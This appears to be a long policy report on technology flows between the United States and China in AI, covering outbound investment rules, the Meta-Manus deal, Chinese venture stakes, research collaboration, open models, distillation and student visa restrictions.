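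The biggest change concerns AI. The proposal would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The Treasury's text calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the ban would not be limited to systems smarter than people. It would also cover Chinese companies with small, specialised models, which investors could often back under the 2025 rules without telling the Treasury. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the prohibitions as unusually broad for an administration that has mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

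The proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including shares bought on the stock market, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). An American pension fund could therefore still buy Alibaba shares in New York. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, according to *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (US Treasury, 2026), and the Treasury must then write a final rule. For now, the 2025 rules apply.

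### Manus

Manus became the test of whether a Chinese startup could still take American money by moving abroad. Its founders started the company in China in 2022 and built an AI agent that browses the web, does research and writes reports. Its Chinese backers included the internet company Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HongShan.

In 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark also invested in Manus. Hornstein reports in *The Asterisk on Benchmark's Manus Exit* that some other American venture capitalists called the investment a national security risk. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn publicly attacked Benchmark in May. The 2025 rules were a poor fit for a company like Manus, which ran its agent largely on other companies' models and so had no need to train one anywhere near the size at which the rules banned investment. Under the October 2026 proposal, model size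 would not matter.

Manus then moved to Singapore. By moving, it got around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and around Chinese rules on sending technology and capital abroad, according to DW. The move also gave Manus access to American models and advanced chips, which helped prepare it for a sale, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

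Meta announced in December 2025 that it would acquire Manus for more than $2 billion. It said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would close its services and operations in China. These commitments answered Washington's usual objection to such companies. Benchmark appeared to have made a large profit on its investment in under a year.

Chinese officials investigated whether Meta's purchase of Manus had broken the country's rules on foreign investment, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo it. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*, noted at the time that it was unclear how Meta could do this. By June Meta had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus's tools, according to Tolomia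 (2026). In August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again.

Meta complied with Beijing's order even though Manus was by then based in Singapore and American-owned. Moving abroad had helped Manus raise money from Americans, but it did not put the company beyond Beijing's reach. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* points out that the decision is a blow to the many Chinese startups that have incorporated in Singapore and elsewhere to stay out of the US-China rivalry.

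It also affects American investors, who need to sell their holdings before their funds close. Hornstein wrote that Benchmark may have celebrated too early, although legal obstacles to dismantling the deal could still protect its profit. A fund that can't count on selling a Chinese-founded company to an American buyer has less reason to invest in one, even where American law still allows the investment.

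## Chinese investment in American startups

Chinese investors also bought stakes in American startups, but on a smaller scale. At the 2018 peak, they invested about a quarter as much venture money as American investors put into China. American officials worried more about what the investors might learn from these companies than about the money.

### What a small stake gives an investor

An investor with 5% of a startup has little control but can still learn a lot. A board member sees the budget, the product plans and any technical problem serious enough to threaten them. A board observer gets the same papers and hears the same discussions but can't vote. Some investors also negotiate a right to regular technical reports. Corporate investors often sign a commercial contract with the startup as well, so their engineers talk to the startup's engineers and see products before release.

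A passive investor does no more than own shares, receive financial statements and get paid if someone buys the company. A limited partner in a venture fund usually has even less contact with the company. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2022), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Chinese institutions use such stakes to gain access to American technology without a CFIUS review. That could happen if the fund's managers share technical information with their backers, but a limited partner who receives only the fund's accounts learns very little.

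In July 2024, American agencies warned startups that some companies that don't intend to invest pretend to conduct due diligence, the checks made before an investment, to extract information from them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Warning Emerging Tech Firms About Rising Foreign Investment Risks* (2024).

### JD.com and ZestFinance

ZestFinance, a Los Angeles company, used machine learning to turn large amounts of personal data into credit scores. In June 2015 the Chinese online retailer JD.com bought a stake of undisclosed size in the company, and the two announced a joint venture in China. Carsten and Tham (2015) reported in *China e-commerce firm JD.com to launch credit-scoring rival to Alibaba's* that the venture would apply ZestFinance's software to data on JD.com's shoppers.

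Baidu invested in ZestFinance a year later. ZestFinance said that AI specialists from both companies planned to work together on Baidu's search, location and payment data. By November 2016, JD.com's finance arm and ZestFinance had a second joint venture, ZRobot, which offered credit ratings and fraud detection to Chinese banks, car-finance companies and small lenders, according to *ZRobot eyes risk-evaluation services* (Fan, 2016).

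JD.com could use the AI of ZestFinance, an American company, in China within about a year and a half of investing in it. JD.com got this access openly, through contracts that ZestFinance wanted and that gave ZestFinance money and a new market. Owning the shares would not have been enough to get it.

Alibaba's investment in Quixey, a Californian startup that built search tools for phone apps, went badly. Axios' *Behind the fall of Quixey* (2017) reports that Alibaba led two funding rounds, in 2013 and 2015, and signed a separate $100 million contract for Quixey's technology. Alibaba had a representative on Quixey's board, and its engineers sometimes sent weekly requests directly to Quixey's. By 2016 Quixey thought Alibaba owed it about $37 million, while Alibaba thought Quixey had not met the terms. They settled for $10 million in cash and a $30 million loan that effectively let Alibaba veto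 new investment. Alibaba used the veto in early 2017, and Quixey shut down.

*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a report by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh for DIUx, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, uses the startup Quixey as an example of how Chinese companies combine several methods to acquire technology. The case shows that a minority investor can gain great power over a startup that is also its supplier and debtor, but it is weaker evidence of technology transfer. Alibaba had invested about $80 million, the product was behind schedule, and Quixey was looking for someone to buy its intellectual property when it closed.

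### How much money crossed

The DIUx report was the most influential count of Chinese investment in American startups. It found that Chinese investors took part in 271 deals worth $11.5 billion in 2015, and 273 deals worth $6.2 billion in 2016. In their summary, Brown and Singh describe this as 10–16% of all venture deals. But the 16% is the share of deal value in 2015 and, like CSET's $40.2 billion, it counts whole funding rounds, including other investors' money. DIUx estimated that the Chinese investors themselves paid $3–4 billion that year, or 4–6% of the $72 billion invested in all venture deals.

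AI was a small part of Chinese investment in American startups. Between January 2010 and October 2017, Chinese investors joined 81 funding rounds for American AI companies, and these rounds raised about $1.3 billion in total. If Chinese investors supplied the same share of the money as in 2015, they invested around $400 million. Their interest was growing, though, since 69 of the 81 rounds took place from 2014 onward.

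Hanemann and colleagues estimate that Chinese investment in American startups peaked at $4.7 billion in 2018, counting only the estimated Chinese share of each funding round. In January 2019 their research firm, Rhodium Group, had estimated $3 billion for 2018, according to Reuters' *Chinese tech investors flee Silicon Valley as Trump tightens scrutiny* (2019). The estimate rose by more than half, which suggests that these databases miss much of the investment at first.

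It is also unclear which firms count as Chinese. The DIUx report lists GGV Capital and GSR Ventures as Chinese venture firms, but the House Select Committee later investigated both as American firms funding China. Their deals could appear both in counts of Chinese investment in the United States and in counts of American investment in China.

MacroPolo (2018) called the DIUx report's account of China's technology-transfer system prescient but argued that the report reflected a misunderstanding of Chinese early-stage investors. Many had ordinary financial motives. A Washington Post article that NDTV republished in 2016 describes investors that included technology companies, state-owned enterprises and wealthy Chinese people who wanted to grow their money outside the country.

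### Whether knowledge follows the money

The main test is *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020), which covers 344 companies from 32 countries that invested in 3,560 American startups between 1976 and 2015. About half of the startups had at least one patent.

A patent cites earlier patents to mark where its own claims begin. If Japanese companies cite patents in a field more often after one of them invests in an American startup in that field, they may have learned something from the investment. Akcigit and colleagues tested this with difference-in-differences. They matched each field in which a country's companies made a first investment with another in which the country had similar patent and citation numbers over the previous five years but never invested. They then compared changes in the two fields over the next five years, using only American patents so that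 the standard was the same for every country.

The paper gives its main results as 17% more patents and 31% more citations, but these are differences in logarithms. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.

| Change in the startup's field, relative to the comparison field | All foreign corporate investors | Chinese corporate investors |
|---|---|---|
| Patents from the investor's country | +19% | +49% |
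| 95% range | 14% to 23% | 19% to 86% |
| Citations to patents in the field | +37% | +88% |
| 95% range | 29% to 45% | 28% to 175% |

The two fields followed similar trends before the investment and diverged in the year it happened. This pattern would be unlikely if the investing country had already been moving into the field. The result also held in a comparison with the same field in a similar country that did not invest.

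Neither check rules out the possibility that a company invests abroad because it is about to expand its own research in the same field, in which case its patents would have increased anyway. For this reason, Akcigit, Ates and colleagues call their results suggestive, and in *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (2024) they describe them as correlations.

They also looked at individual investors. Among startups with patents, the chance that an investor cited its startup's patents in a given year rose from 4% to nearly 8% after the investment. Much of that increase came from startups having more patents to cite, and adjusting for this left a rise of about two percentage points. This test has no comparison group, and an investor might cite a startup more often simply because the investor's patent lawyers now know the startup exists.

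### When blocking investment helps

Akcigit and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the choice facing the American government. In the model, two countries compete in many industries, and each industry has one established company from each country. An American entrepreneur sometimes has an idea good enough to replace an American market leader. If no American investor will fund it, the foreign company that trails the leader can. If that company also declines, the idea is abandoned.

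In the model, a foreign company that invests in a startup falls further behind at first, because it has helped to create a stronger competitor. In return it gets half of the startup's profits and learns faster, with chances to catch up coming at a rate of 0.55 a year instead of 0.50. Most of these chances close the gap by one step, but 2.5% close it completely. Companies far behind have the most to gain, so they invest most, while companies almost level with the leader don't invest at all. The patent data fit this pattern, since foreign companies were more likely to invest in fields where their country lagged the United States.

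The model also includes a security cost,

C = χΩ²Y,

where Y is national output, Ω measures how many foreign companies hold stakes in American ones, and χ sets how dangerous those stakes are. Because Ω is squared, doubling the number of foreign investors quadruples the cost. A startup choosing an investor ignores this cost because the whole country bears it, so the government may have a reason to intervene.

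Whether the US government should lower its barriers to foreign corporate investment depends on the security cost, χ. The researchers initially set χ at 1.6% of GDP, roughly what the United States spent on nuclear weapons in the five decades after the Second World War. At that level, Americans would be best off if the government cut the barriers by 52%. Changing the assumptions about learning speed and profit shares reduces the best cut to between 10% and 48%. If the security cost is 2.3% of GDP, the government should raise the barriers.

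The model probably overstates the value of foreign money. It assumes an idea of this kind has only a 9.3% chance of finding an American investor. The researchers chose that figure to match the 63% of venture-backed companies with patents that had at least one foreign venture investor. Many of those companies presumably had American investors too, and foreign corporations supplied less than 4% of American venture money in 2015. If most startups could have raised the money at home, blocking foreign investors would harm the United States much less than the model implies.

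Akcigit and colleagues reply that foreign money may matter more in fields such as hardware, citing Kateeva, a Californian company that made equipment for manufacturing displays. American funds lost patience with its slow progress. Chinese investors then supplied most of an $88 million funding round in 2016, and in 2019 a Chinese loan gave them control of the board. The arrangement kept Kateeva working for several more years, but the United States lost control of the company.

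### How far this applies to China and AI

The larger effect for Chinese investors comes from only 1,940 observations, compared with 38,678 for all countries. The Chinese sample implies about 90 technology fields or slightly more. A startup with patents in six fields counts six times, so there may have been far fewer deals. The data end in 2015, and most Chinese investment came near or after that date. The countries that invested the most money were Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

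China's research was also growing quickly in those years. If its companies tended to invest in fields that Beijing was already promoting, patents in those fields would have risen faster with or without the American stakes. The check against similar countries would help detect this, but the researchers don't report it for China alone. The Chinese figures are good reason to think the effect isn't limited to friendly countries, but they are too uncertain to show it is larger for China.

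The implications for AI are less clear. The effect was larger in fields whose patents often cite academic research (26% more patents) than in other fields (11%). AI inventors draw heavily on academic work, so AI might belong in the first group. However, the researchers explain the larger effect by saying that such fields are hard to learn from the outside, which is less true of AI, with its open papers and code. In their model, an investor gains less when it could have learned the same things without investing.

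Patents also don't capture tacit knowledge. Engineers might pick it up by working on a joint project, but an observer at a quarterly board meeting is unlikely to learn much of it. A contract like JD.com's with ZestFinance could therefore transfer more AI know-how than a larger stake with a board seat.

### The 2018 law

Before 2018 CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business, which excluded joint ventures and most minority stakes. Companies chose whether to notify it of a deal, though it could also open reviews itself. It handled about 150 deals a year, according to DIUx.

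The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which became law in August 2018, extended reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to small stakes in businesses that work on critical technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. A small stake counts if it comes with a board or observer seat, access to technical information that isn't public, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. Stakes without these rights remain exempt, including those of most limited partners. Investors must notify CFIUS before making some of the covered investments.

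The law defines critical technology mainly using export-control lists, which cover little ordinary AI software. So a Chinese company could still buy a small stake in many AI startups without triggering a review, especially those that held no sensitive data.

The case of TuSimple, a San Diego company that developed self-driving trucks, shows what CFIUS can demand. Sun Dream, an affiliate of the Chinese internet company Sina, invested in 2017 and owned about a fifth of TuSimple when the company listed on the stock market in 2021. CFIUS reviewed the stake that year. Under a settlement announced in February 2022, Sun Dream kept its shares but agreed not to buy more, and its two representatives were to leave the board. TuSimple agreed to limit access to its data and appoint a security officer. The 2018 law's wider powers apply only to later investments, so CFIUS probably relied on its older authority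 over deals that give a foreign investor control.

### Separating the law from China's own limits

Beijing started to tighten its controls on money leaving the country in late 2016, after Chinese companies had announced $213 billion of foreign acquisitions that year. The controls affected some venture funds. Westlake Ventures, a Silicon Valley fund owned by the Hangzhou city government, had raised $66 million, but $50 million of it still needed permission to leave China when DIUx compiled its report.

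The controls seem to have hit large acquisitions much harder than startup investment. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell by about a third in 2017, a year before the new law. Chinese investors still joined 218 venture deals in the first ten months of 2017, a rate of about 260 a year, only slightly below 2016. Venture deals are smaller, and companies such as Alibaba had already raised dollars by listing in New York. In August 2017 Beijing also restricted Chinese purchases of foreign property, hotels and sports clubs while encouraging investment in high-tech companies.

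Chinese venture investment kept growing for more than a year after Beijing's controls began and fell only after Congress acted. Reuters, which interviewed more than 35 people in the industry, reported in January 2019 that investors had rushed to finish deals before August 2018 and had invested little since. This timing suggests that the American law reduced startup investment, while Beijing's controls probably explain much of the earlier fall in acquisitions.

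The law had less effect than the collapse in late 2018 suggests, because investors had made some of the missing deals early. The trade war and a shortage of venture money in China would also have reduced investment. A 2020 VoxEU summary by Akcigit and colleagues mentioned anecdotal reports of a sharp drop, but the 2023 revision of *Fencing off Silicon Valley* describes Chinese investment in American startups as still "robust", citing Rhodium's 2021 figures.

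A better test would compare Chinese investment in startups that the law covers with investment in those it doesn't, such as shopping apps that hold little personal data. Controls on money leaving China should affect both groups, while CFIUS should mainly affect the first.

Neither the DIUx count nor Rhodium's 2021 edition extends beyond 2020, so it is hard to estimate how much Chinese venture money now reaches American AI startups. Direct investment had fallen to less than $5 billion by 2022, about a tenth of its 2016 level, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese venture investors were still focusing on American AI in 2024, according to that year's warning to startups, which did not indicate how much they were investing.

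## Joint papers, citations and shared models

Researchers in the United States and China also exchange ideas by writing papers together, citing each other's work and downloading each other's models. Co-authors usually know each other, often because one of them has moved from one country to the other, whereas anyone with an internet connection can read a paper or download a model. Comparing joint papers with citations and downloads therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the exchange needed people to travel.

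### Joint papers at one conference

In January 2026 the magazine WIRED counted the NeurIPS 2025 papers that had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. It found 141 among the 5,290 accepted papers, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. Joint papers rose by 5% while accepted papers rose by 18%, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. With so few joint papers, chance could easily produce a fall of that size.

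The rate of about 3% understates collaboration, because many of the 5,290 papers had no author in either country. About a third of NeurIPS authors worked in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's count. If between a third and a half of the papers had a US-based author, joint papers made up 5% to 8% of that group.

The count also goes by institution and ignores where people come from. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student and a Chinese-born professor, both at Stanford, counts as purely American. Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. Most of that work would not appear as collaboration between the two countries.

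Other papers may count as joint without much collaboration. A student who starts a project at Tsinghua and finishes it at Princeton can list both universities. Praas and colleagues note that many leading authors hold both a university post and a company post. Someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could count as American or Chinese. There are only 141 joint papers, so misjudging 30 of them would change the rate by about a fifth.

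### Growth until about 2020, then a relative decline

Over a longer period, the number of joint AI papers grew greatly. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 in a decade. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, attributes the growth to heavy spending on AI in both countries and to the many Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and kept in touch with colleagues there.

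Growth in joint AI papers slowed sharply around 2021, although two editions of the AI Index give conflicting figures for that year. The South China Morning Post reported the earlier edition's count of about 9,660 joint papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2020. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) quotes the following year's edition, in which the number rose by 2.1%, the smallest increase since 2010. The fall may have become a small rise because databases take time to record the latest papers. Joint papers across all subjects fell 5% in 2021, but Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) treated AI as an exception.

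Whether collaboration rose or fell in these years also depends on which country's papers it is measured against. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers about 497,000 papers up to 2021, finds that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped slightly since 2017. The two trends differ because China's output grew much faster. For example, if each country writes 100 papers and 10 are joint, the joint share is 10% for both. If China's output then grows to 300 while America's stays at 100, and 20 papers are joint, the American share rises to 20% and the Chinese share falls to about 7%.

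*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that the American share of the world's AI papers fell from 28% in 2000 to 12% in 2025, while the Chinese share rose from 5% to 36%.

Collaboration appears to have declined since 2021, at least in relative terms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021, then split into rival groups from 2022. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less joint work between China and the United States. Kan and Meghjani reported for Bloomberg News that only a quarter of China's international papers across 74 technologies now involve Americans, whereas a decade ago more than half did.

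The United States and China can be each other's most frequent partners, and write more joint papers than any other pair of countries, yet still collaborate less than expected. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* estimates how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if partners were random, given how much each country collaborates in total. This adjustment matters because a small number of papers can be a large share of a country's collaborations. In 2021, France wrote 52 AI papers with Tunisia and 198 with Italy, but these were 15% of Tunisia's collaborations and 5% of Italy's.

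By this standard, the United States and China have fallen further below the expected number of joint papers since 2000, even as the actual number rose. The study expresses the gap in standard deviations, a measure that becomes more sensitive as the number of papers grows, so a constant shortfall could look like a widening one. A version that corrects for this showed an even stronger divergence.

### Whether joint papers are better

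*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) covers 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It assigns each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. A paper counts as joint if it is led from the United States or China and has at least one co-author working in the other. By this definition, about 6% of American-led and 6% of Chinese-led AI papers were joint in 2018.

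Joint papers tend to have more authors, and the Chinese-led ones more often come from leading institutions. Both traits could attract citations even if the collaboration itself didn't help. The researchers therefore matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same team size and last author's institution. For example, they would compare a five-author Tsinghua-led paper from 2018 that had an American co-author only with five-author Tsinghua-led papers from that year that had none. They then counted the citations each paper received in its first two years.

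| Year | Gain for American-led papers with a Chinese co-author | Gain for Chinese-led papers with an American co-author |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | −17% | +116% |
| 2010 | −6% | +103% |
| 2014 | +18% | +81% |
| 2016 | +58% | +52% |
| 2018 | +57% | +45% |

American teams gained no measurable citations from working with Chinese co-authors until about 2015, and the three earliest American figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since then both sides have gained about equally. In 2018 American-led joint papers averaged 16.3 citations, against 10.4 for matched papers, and Chinese-led joint papers averaged 11.4, against 7.9.

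Part of the gain could come from stronger authors pairing up. Matching papers by institution doesn't rule this out, because the Tsinghua professors who write with MIT colleagues may be the best at Tsinghua. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the gain remained, especially in recent years. But a professor may save the most promising projects for foreign partners, or attract better co-authors from abroad than at home, and this comparison can't rule out either.

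Colleagues in both countries also hear about a joint paper, and some will cite it because they know an author. AlShebli and colleagues tried to remove this effect by ignoring American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led ones, and still found a gain. However, this test keeps all the Chinese citations of an American-led paper with a Chinese co-author, which are the extra citations that co-author would be likely to bring. Counting only citations from third countries would be a cleaner test.

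The best evidence against the audience explanation is that joint papers were more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. This suggests that the papers were better on average, though it doesn't show that working together made them better.

American-led papers also did better with Australian, British or Canadian co-authors, which suggests that part of the gain comes from international teams in general. Among the partners examined, American researchers gained the most from working with China, while Chinese researchers gained more from working with several other countries than with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose if the two stop collaborating, but they call the comparison exploratory.

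### Joint papers and people who moved

Joint papers depend heavily on people who have worked in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote about 54% of their later papers with co-authors based in the United States, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42% of their papers with co-authors in China, compared with 1.5% for others. The study infers moves from the institutions listed on papers, so name-matching errors may affect these figures, but they are unlikely to account for differences this large.

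The share of returnees' papers written with people in the United States fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later. Among scientists who had gone to the United States, the share written with people in China rose from 45% to 51%. Scientists who stay in the United States may therefore be a more durable link between the two countries than those who return to China.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many joint papers involved a mover. People who had moved from the other country made up about 2% of AI scientists in China and 5% of those in the United States. If the study's rates apply to everyone, movers account for about a third of the joint papers written by scientists in China and three-fifths of those written by scientists in the United States. Since a paper counts if it has a mover on either side, at least three-fifths of joint papers probably involved one. The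 true share could well be higher, because the study doesn't count people who left China before publishing anything, including many doctoral students.

### Who cites whom

Researchers can cite foreign work without any contact abroad, but everywhere they favour work from their own country. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this home bias using 3.75 million articles in 461 leading journals. They took the share of citations to a country's papers that came from that country and subtracted the country's share of the world's papers. If nationality made no difference, a country that wrote 15% of all papers would supply about 15% of the citations to its own work.

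| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that come from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Share of the world's papers | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias | 42.3 points | 15.9 points |

China's home bias was the largest of any country and had grown from 28.5 points in 2000. Foreign researchers wrote 85% of the world's papers but supplied only 43% of the citations to Chinese work. That is about half of what their numbers would predict, compared with about four-fifths for American work.

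The measure doesn't show whether Chinese researchers cite each other too much or foreigners neglect Chinese work. Qiu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and mention pressure to cite colleagues and influential senior scientists. They also found that in countries with a strong bias, papers citing work from their own country were less likely to be on the same topic as the work they cited. Specialisation could explain some of the bias, though, since researchers in one country often work on the same narrow problems and have good reason to cite each other.

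*Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, by the same three researchers, found that Chinese chemistry papers received 28% fewer citations from American researchers than papers of similar quality from other countries. The gap was smaller only for Chinese scientists with unusually strong networks in the United States.

Neither study covers AI conferences, where much of the field's best work appears. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* finds that AI researchers in the two countries also cite each other less than their output would predict, and that this gap has widened too. The neglect may be smaller in AI, because AI papers are usually free to read online.

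### What open models carry

Researchers can use a method without citing its inventor or knowing anyone who has used it. In WIRED's sample of NeurIPS papers, 292 with authors at Chinese institutions used the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Meta's Llama models appeared in 106 papers, and Alibaba's Qwen models in 63. The figure for transformers is surely too low, because nearly every modern language model is a transformer, including Llama and Qwen, and China-based authors probably wrote around 2,000 of the sampled papers. WIRED most likely counted only papers that discussed the transformer explicitly.

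An open-weight model such as Llama is a set of files containing its parameters and a description of its layout. Anyone who downloads it gets the result of a training run that someone else paid for. They can run it, study what happens inside it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples to make it better at a particular job. A university team that can't afford to train a large model can start its research from one.

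The files don't include most of what a team would need to build the next model. They rarely come with the training text, the rules for filtering it, or a record of failed runs. *K2-Horizon* is unusual in publishing some of this, including a count of rewinds and loss spikes. Developers also differ in what they allow. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends work by Irene Solaiman that treats openness as a matter of degree, depending on the licence, the cost of running the model and access to its data. Cost alone can be a barrier, since a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 needs several expensive chips just to hold its parameters.

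Papers have similar gaps. They convey simple designs well, such as the shortcut in a residual network, which takes a few lines of code, but they convey the judgment needed to manage a long training run poorly. Even a published design takes work to reproduce. Xiangyu Zhang, for example, spent two months reproducing AlexNet.

Models now move from China to the United States as well. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, points out that Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers when Washington ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order limits what government offices can run but doesn't stop American researchers from downloading the model or reading DeepSeek's papers.

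### Distillation

Developers can also use distillation to learn from a model they can't download. They send a stronger model many questions, often through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and train their own model to produce the same answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, their model can learn to imitate the intermediate steps too.

Distillation passes on some of the stronger model's abilities, but it doesn't reveal that model's design, its training data or how its developers kept training stable. Developers who use distillation also need a reasonably good model of their own to start with.

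Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. DeepSeek did so openly in January 2025, when it released smaller models, based on Llama and Qwen, that it had trained on R1's answers. The dispute in 2026 was about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission. Reuters reported that American officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, while Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about whether distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap or one factor among several.

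Outsiders can't easily measure how much a model gains from distillation, because someone would have to train it twice, with and without the stronger model's answers, and only its developers could do that. Distillation requires access to the stronger model but no travel, so American companies can make it harder by closing accounts and hiding their models' reasoning.

### How much would have crossed without travel

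*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of China's AI papers without foreign partners, and that fewer than 12% had co-authors in the United States. It concludes that outside learning played a secondary role in China's growth. The figures don't support that conclusion very well, because they measure collaboration, and people can learn a great deal without collaborating. A professor in Shanghai with an American doctorate can write a paper without foreign co-authors, and so can a student who learned the subject from American papers and code.

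Published methods would mostly have reached China even if no researchers had moved between the two countries. The transformer, scaling laws and Llama were all available to people who had never left China, and DeepSeek's staff, most of whom trained there, built on them. Having experienced people nearby probably sped up adoption, by months in some cases, but Chinese laboratories would very likely have adopted the transformer without them.

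If at least three-fifths of joint papers involve someone who moved between the two countries, most would probably not exist in their present form without migration. The authors would have written other papers with other people, so science would have lost less than the number of joint papers suggests. Tacit knowledge about training large models probably also depends on people moving, but it leaves little trace in papers or citations, so they can't show how much of it passed between the two countries.

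American researchers may rely more than Chinese researchers do on personal contact to learn about the other country's work. Chinese AI inventors already draw heavily on American work, whereas in chemistry American scientists tend to overlook Chinese papers unless the authors have strong American networks. If AI follows the same pattern, fewer Chinese students and returnees with American ties would mean that Americans miss more of what Chinese laboratories publish. Open-weight models may partly make up for this, because American engineers can use Qwen without knowing anyone at Alibaba.

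## Restrictions on students and researchers, and their measured effects

Since 2018 the US government has made it harder for some Chinese students and researchers to enter the country, and riskier for those already there to work with colleagues in China. More recently it has tried to make it more expensive for foreigners of any nationality to stay after finishing a degree. Few of these measures mention AI, and economists have mostly measured their effects across all the sciences. The most thorough study finds that Chinese students began turning away from American doctorates in 2016, before most of the restrictions existed.

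### American measures and their legal status

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to 2022. Its stated purpose was to protect American technology from Chinese economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged professors with hiding Chinese posts or grants from the American agencies that funded them. Prosecutors brought only 77 cases, according to a tally cited in Flynn, Glennon and colleagues' *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), but the initiative affected many more researchers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues write in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (2024) that it added paperwork to joint projects between Chinese and American researchers and made such projects harder to fund.

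Proclamation 10043, in force since 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or done research for Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Because the test is mainly where someone has studied or worked, it can cover a machine-learning student who has never done military work. 虎嗅网 reports visa refusals for students from Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, all of which teach computing.

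Visa screening became stricter for all student applicants in 2025. The State Department briefly stopped scheduling student visa interviews in late May, and when it resumed, it required applicants to make their social media accounts public. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". He did not define the fields, so applicants in science and engineering can't easily judge their risk. The same year, the administration suddenly ended the legal status of thousands of international students, according to *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work* (Ma and Hollingsworth, 2026).

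President Trump's September 2025 proclamation set a $100,000 fee for certain new H-1B work visa petitions. The fee applied mainly to petitions for workers still abroad, so most graduates switching from a student visa inside the country did not have to pay it. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in a case that 20 states had brought (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Judge Haywood Gilliam in California also blocked it (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026). He found that the agencies had skipped legally required rulemaking steps (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

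In August, between the two rulings, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a new fee of $103,265. Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to restrict the visa on new grounds. The fee would apply to petitions that count towards the annual cap, so companies would pay it but universities would not.

DHS also tried to limit how long students can stay. Under the existing system, called duration of status, students may stay as long as they are properly enrolled. A rule that DHS completed in July 2026 would replace this with a fixed stay of up to four years, after which students would need government approval to continue. Science doctorates usually take longer than that, so most doctoral students would have to apply in the middle of their research. Judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the rule nationwide on 14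 September, before it took effect, according to NAFSA, an association of international educators that is among the plaintiffs. A higher court could still overturn his order (Times Higher Education, *Trump's four-year visa cap blocked in courts*, 2026).

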